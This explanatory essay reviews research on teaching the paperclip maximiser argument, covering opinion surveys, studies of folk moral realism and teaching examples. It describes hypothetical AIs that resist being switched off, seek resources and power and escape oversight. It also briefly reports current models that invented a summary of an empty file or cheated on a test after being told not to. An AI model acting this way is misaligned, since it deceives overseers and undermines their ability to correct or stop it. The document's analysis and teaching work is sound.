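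None of the listed themes is about companies' motives, though the students of 2026 readily brought them up. The difference may come from the question, the sample or three years of AI advertising.

Opinion has probably moved since. Franzen cites a Blue Rose Research poll from 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon resigned. In it, 64 per cent of about 2,300 people thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. The firm is aligned with the Democratic Party, and a technology think tank has accused it of asking leading questions about AI. The poll asked what people expected to happen, while the 2023 survey asked what the world's priorities should be, so we can't tell from the two results how many people changed their minds.

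## Why these ideas are hard to grasp, and what helps

The paperclip maximiser argument is hard to follow partly because it uses everyday words in unusual senses and contradicts the expectation that a clever mind will also be sensible. The example also sounds silly, and many answers to newcomers' questions make sense only once they have understood another answer. But some listeners resist because the argument has real gaps, which a better explanation won't close.

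### Sorting the eight questions

Most of the eight questions have more than one cause. The table is a judgement based on the answers in earlier sections, since nobody has measured why students ask each question.

| Question | Main causes of difficulty |
|---|---|
| Why would an AI have a utility function? | Technical terms; a real gap |
| How can a program that only answers prompts want anything? | Ordinary words in a technical sense; an example unlike chatbots |
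| Would it not understand what we meant? | Expecting human judgement; a misleading example |
| Would it not realise that the goal is dumb? | Expecting human judgement; ordinary words in a technical sense |
| Why would it seek resources or improve itself? | Needs an earlier answer; a real gap |
| Why could we not just switch it off? | Needs earlier answers; a real gap |
| Would it become superintelligent, and would that give it power? | Ordinary words in a technical sense; a real gap |
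| Is it science fiction, hype or a distraction? | A silly example; doubts about the speaker |

In ordinary speech, an "intelligent" person has some wisdom as well as skill, so a student who says that an intelligent machine wouldn't do anything as stupid as turning the world into paperclips is using the word correctly. In the paperclip argument, "intelligent" means only good at predicting, planning and achieving goals. A teacher can avoid the confusion by dropping the word and asking, "Would a machine that is very good at planning see that paperclips are pointless?", which is much less leading than asking the same about an intelligent machine.

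The words "want" and "goal" cause similar trouble, because most people associate them with feelings. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), a survey of Americans, found that people were more willing to say that language models can cooperate than that they have values, motivation or goals. A lecturer who begins with an AI's final goal therefore begins with something many listeners doubt an AI can have.

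The answer to the off-switch question depends on other answers. A student asks why nobody could turn the machine off, and the teacher says it would resist because it can't make paperclips when it is off. The student then asks why a clever machine would care about paperclips. The teacher has to explain first what it means for a machine to have a goal, and then how its goals can be independent of its intelligence. Johnson's class ran out of time, perhaps because each of six questions depended on several others. Many of the answers also have counterarguments, as Gowers found when he went beyond his first objections.

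The paperclips also make the story sound like a joke, and a factory machine that never stops is unlike a chatbot that answers a question and waits. The popular version also blames a careless order, which Yudkowsky's version doesn't.

Clearer teaching can help with all of these, but not with gaps in the argument itself, such as the one that *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* identifies between wanting resources and disempowering humanity. A student who accepts that money is useful but asks why the machine would go as far as disempowering humanity has understood the argument and found a weak point in it.

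### Do people expect a clever machine to be good?

The instructor of the 2026 politics students suspected that many of them believed that objective moral truths exist and that a sufficiently intelligent AI would know and follow them. Psychologists have studied the first belief, about morality, for much longer than the second, about intelligence, and they disagree about how common the first is.

In *The psychology of meta-ethics*, Goodwin and Darley (2008) gave 50 Princeton undergraduates 26 statements about facts, ethics, social conventions and taste, and asked whether each was true, false or an opinion. They then picked some statements that each student felt strongly about and told the student that another participant disagreed. A statement scored 3 if the student had called it true or false and thought the other person was surely mistaken, 1 if the student had called it an opinion and thought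 neither person had to be mistaken, and 2 for a mixture. In a second experiment, they asked 76 students whether a statement could have a correct answer instead of whether it was true.

| Type of statement | Average score, first experiment | Average score, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | 2.91 | 2.70 |
| Ethics | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Social convention | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Taste | 1.34 | 1.43 |

On these scores, students treated ethics as almost as objective as fact. But the scores cover only statements that the students felt strongly about, and their views varied widely from one issue to another. In the first experiment, 61 per cent said it was true that robbing a bank to pay for a holiday is wrong, while only 2 per cent said it was true that abortion is permissible in the case described. Only 13 of the 50 students treated all eight ethical statements alike. The philosopher Thomas Pölzler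 has since argued that this and other early studies show that most people are pluralists, who think some moral questions have objective answers and others don't.

Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, thought earlier studies had offered too few answers and had often confused objectivity with other things, such as how widely a moral rule applies. They gave 117 people careful explanations and more answers to choose from. About 77 per cent of answers about morality in general, and 89 per cent of answers about particular cases, denied that there are moral truths independent of what people think. Half of the participants consistently denied this, and none consistently said that such truths exist.

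The choice of answers may have affected this result. In one task, four of the six options were denials of objective moral truth, so somebody choosing at random would have picked one 67 per cent of the time. Participants did so 68 per cent of the time. The tasks about disagreements are better evidence, because participants denied objective moral truth more often in them and, in a separate check, mostly treated scientific statements as objective. But the material was hard, and only 35 per cent of the students in the sample sorted all 14 practice sentences correctly at the first attempt.

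People may also judge differently when one side of a disagreement isn't human. Participants in experiments by Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues tended to say that both sides were right when one belonged to a radically different culture or species. Sousa, Allard and colleagues dispute this in *Folk Moral Objectivism* (2021), arguing that people treat harm as objectively wrong when they think it is unjust. They found high rates of objectivist answers when they varied whether an alien could understand the harm. The alien example is closer to a paperclip maximiser, whose mind is stranger than that of a classmate who disagrees.

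None of these studies can show what people expect of a clever machine. Someone could believe in moral truth and still doubt that an AI would discover it or care about it. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine studies, with 3,895 people, that tested these expectations directly. In two pilot studies, participants rated an AI comparable to current models, then read that a breakthrough had rapidly increased either its intelligence or its morality. Those who read that it had become more intelligent also rated it as more moral than before. Across the project, people inferred moral motivation as well as moral competence.

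In another pilot, the AI had shown its intelligence through a breakthrough in vaccine research, which Myers and Everett note as a possible confound, since making vaccines sounds kind as well as clever. Participants who read about greater intelligence also thought the AI more dangerous, so they weren't simply reassured. People can also think an AI has become more moral without expecting it to be better than humans. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), participants rated the chance that a computer could ever surpass a human in moral intelligence at 2.62 on average, where 3 meant "somewhat" likely.

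The instructor was therefore probably right that people link intelligence with goodness, but they don't need a theory of moral truth to do that. They may have watched chatbots become cleverer and better behaved at the same time, and concluded that greater intelligence caused the better behaviour. Myers and Everett point out that more capable models do tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, largely because companies work hard to train them that way. A teacher can probably skip the debate about moral realism and explain that a capable model without the safety training doesn't behave as well.

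### What 111 experts knew

Experts find some of these ideas unfamiliar too. Field emailed his survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and about 10 per cent replied. About two-thirds of the 111 respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were AI safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the research.

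He found two clusters of belief. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future AIs won't have their own goals, that we can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. They also tended to want human-level AI sooner. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to expect advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and to give safety research a higher priority. The clusters are correlations between answers, so one person could hold some beliefs from both.

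Despite the clusters, respondents also agreed on a good deal. About 77 per cent thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17 per cent thought safety work often wastes time. But people can be concerned about catastrophe without it being their main worry. RAi UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked over 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, and reports that their answers differed sharply from the headlines about doom.

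Field writes in his abstract that only 21 per cent of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but that figure is too low. He explains in the main text that the 21 per cent are those who knew the concept well or knew a fair amount about it. A table gives 63 per cent who had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves about 16 per cent who knew a little. Those 16 per cent had therefore heard of the concept, as had some of the 63 per cent.

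Experts who knew more about the concept were somewhat less likely to dismiss the risk. Of those familiar with it, 29 per cent thought future AIs would be tools without their own goals, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Familiarity had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated and −0.30 with thinking we can always turn AIs off, so it accounts for about 5 and 9 per cent of the variation in those two answers. Its correlation with the view that researchers should be concerned was only 0.09.

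Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so the concern may come first. A person's job could also explain both their familiarity and their concern. Suppose that learning a particular safety concept changes nobody's mind, and that ten of 100 experts are safety researchers, who all know the concept and are all worried. Of the other 90, 30 know it and 60 don't, and half of each group are worried. Then 25 of the 40 who know the concept are worried, or 62.5 per cent, against 50 per cent of those who don't.

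Another of Field's results shows why it is risky to read too much into such correlations. Experts who knew more about Markov random fields, a technical tool in machine learning, were more likely to think that human-level AI is too far away to worry about. The correlation was 0.28, about as strong as the ones above, but it is implausible that teaching people about Markov random fields would make them complacent about AI.

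The survey included an experiment in which Field randomly assigned each participant a short reading and asked about their beliefs before and after it. Three of the readings were warnings, by Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, an article from *Wired* that didn't mention human-level AI or extinction, was the baseline. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance, and no text clearly raised it more than the others. Participants found Russell's the most agreeable.

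Explanations may still help despite this result. Only 87 people got past the readings, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only large effects. Each reading also took less than five minutes. But the experiment doesn't support the idea that a brief introduction to the argument will make experts worry.

### Sceptics who had done the reading

Unfamiliarity doesn't seem to explain all scepticism about AI risk. For *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*, Trötzmüller (2022) interviewed 22 members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways to do good and takes AI risk unusually seriously. All of them thought that AI couldn't plausibly cause extinction by itself or that the movement overrated AI safety. Only 10 per cent had spent less than ten hours on the subject, and 40 per cent had spent at least 100 hours.

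Some thought AI lacked an ingredient nobody had identified, so progress on the others brought it no closer to general intelligence. Others expected people to check an AI's plans before carrying them out, or thought humans working together would always be stronger than a single machine. One found the paperclip problem nice to talk about but said nobody could describe scientifically how a machine would turn matter into processing power. These are mostly doubts about whether the AI would be capable enough or could escape oversight, so a clearer account of its goals wouldn't answer them.

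A few of the objections look weaker now. Four months before ChatGPT came out, one interviewee said that a computer wouldn't answer a complex or nuanced question. Trötzmüller thought some of the arguments were well reasoned and others had convincing replies that the interviewees had never come across. He had specifically asked for people who thought the concern was overblown, and he didn't count how often each argument came up, so the interviews show the range of objections among informed sceptics but not which are most common.

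The style of an explanation also seems to matter. Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts in 2022, and according to Field, machine learning researchers preferred material written by their peers, with more technical detail and less philosophy. For them, the paperclip maximiser may be a particularly bad place to start.

### An argument about music

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a 2024 test of arguments about AI risk on the American public. Katja Grace and Nathan Young polled about 570 people in four rounds, with 500 in the main round. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was and gave a new estimate.

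In the main round, 20 per cent raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent didn't change it. The real arguments raised estimates by 1.3 percentage points on average. That is small compared with the average starting estimate of 24 per cent, though the median starting estimate was only 11 per cent.

One of the eleven arguments was a sham. It was presented as being about a threat to humanity, but its only point was that AI might contribute substantially to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling, although it was third worst at raising their estimates of the risk. A person who calls an argument compelling may therefore not have followed it. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26 per cent to 0.

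Some participants also saw counterarguments listed under their argument. Of these, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. In the second and fourth rounds, which had no counterarguments, estimates rose overall. The counterarguments probably explain much of the difference, but they appeared without replies. A commenter on the post suggested adding a reply to each.

Arguments about ordinary human activity getting out of hand, including one about dangerous tools and one about the speed of change, raised estimates most. Arguments about hostile or superior new agents, which include the paperclip maximiser, did less well, and the argument from expert opinion did worst. Another commenter pointed out that this last argument mentioned experts who gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction, which may have drawn people with higher estimates down towards that figure.

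Grace calls this poll "small and scrappy" and says it was done without careful analysis or error checking. Each argument in the main round had only about 45 readers, so the ranking could easily change in another sample. People who entered their answers with buttons also gave much lower starting estimates than people who used the other methods. The poll is stronger evidence that short arguments change people's views very little than that any one argument is best.

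### Coffee, stamps and paperclips

Teachers can choose from several examples, which clarify different parts of the argument.

Russell's coffee robot illustrates one step in the argument, which is how a machine could have a reason to protect itself without fearing death. The example takes a minute to explain and doesn't involve superintelligence. But it assumes that the robot's only goal is coffee, which is the assumption critics dispute. A coffee robot guarding its off switch also doesn't sound like a threat to humanity.

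In one of his introductory videos, Robert Miles uses a story about a stamp collector to explain what "intelligent" means in the argument. The collector builds a machine with an internet connection and a very accurate model of the world. The machine considers every sequence of data it could send over a year, predicts how many stamps each would bring in, and sends the best one. Some sequences order stamps from online auctions. Others get more stamps by hijacking the world's printers, and the ones that get the most turn people into stamps, because people contain the carbon, hydrogen and oxygen that stamps are made of. The machine does this only by searching, without anger or any other feeling, so the story is a good answer to anyone who pictures the *Terminator*. But no real computer could search like that, and the story leaves out training, which is how a modern AI gets whatever goals it has.

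The browser game *Universal Paperclips*, by Frank Lantz, lets students play as the paperclip maximiser. The player starts by making one paperclip at a time and ends by using up the universe. *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (Pisan, 2026) describes using the game as the first assignment in a course with 46 students at the University of Washington Bothell. The students recorded their milestones in a shared spreadsheet and wrote two or three pages connecting the game to five topics, including instrumental convergence, the orthogonality thesis and whether an agent that perfectly fulfils its utility function can be called evil.

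Players may be surprised to find themselves buying machines and computing power that nobody told them to want. But Lantz designed the game to make expansion work, so playing it can't show that a real AI would succeed. Players also enjoy watching a number go up, which may reinforce the idea that a machine would need a similar feeling.

Examples from current models work best against the complaint that the paperclip story is nothing like real AI. A model that invents a summary of an empty file, or cheats in a test after being told not to, shows that understanding the rules is different from following them. But these models had narrow aims, and students may see their behaviour as an ordinary software fault that the company will fix. Even the attack on Hugging Face didn't impress the politics students.

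| Example | What it clarifies | What it may mislead people about |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee robot | Why a machine might protect itself without fear | How single-minded real AIs are, and how serious the harm is |
| Stamp collector | Intelligence as a search for whatever gets the result | How real AIs choose actions and get their goals |
| *Universal Paperclips* | How one goal leads to many others | Whether expansion would succeed, and whether it takes human feelings |
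| Current models | Knowing what people want and doing something else | How lasting and ambitious an AI's goals are |

### An order of explanation

Since the answers depend on one another, it makes sense to start with those that need the least. The following order also puts the paperclips near the end:

1. Describe a current model that knew what its user wanted and did something else.
2. Explain "want" and "intelligent" in terms of behaviour, using a chess program that finds another route when something blocks the first.
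3. Show how training can reward the right result and still teach the wrong goal, as with the cleaning robot that scrubs the pattern off a rug.
4. Ask whether being better at planning would correct that goal.
5. Use the coffee robot to explain self-protection, then extend the reasoning to money and computing power.
6. Discuss whether the AI could get past an off switch and gain real power.
7. Introduce the paperclip maximiser as the extreme case, in which a very capable machine has a single goal with no limit.

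It is best to discuss the real gaps in the argument at the steps where they arise. At the fifth step, for instance, a teacher can explain that wanting more money is a long way from wanting to take over the world. Students will raise objections anyway, and a list of objections with the best replies would give them a fairer picture than either side alone. An advocate might be tempted to leave the objections out, since people in the poll who saw them became less worried.

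No controlled classroom study appears to have tested this order or any other. Pisan roughly reversed it, starting with the game and drawing the concepts from it, and that may work just as well. He makes no claims about what his students learned as a result, and his course had no comparison group.

A proper test could randomly assign classes to start with either the paperclip maximiser or a current AI model. Students could then read an unfamiliar story, say about an AI that plants trees, and explain why the AI might resist being switched off and what would have to be true for it to succeed. The researchers should score those explanations separately from the students' estimates of the risk, because a student can understand the argument and still reject it.
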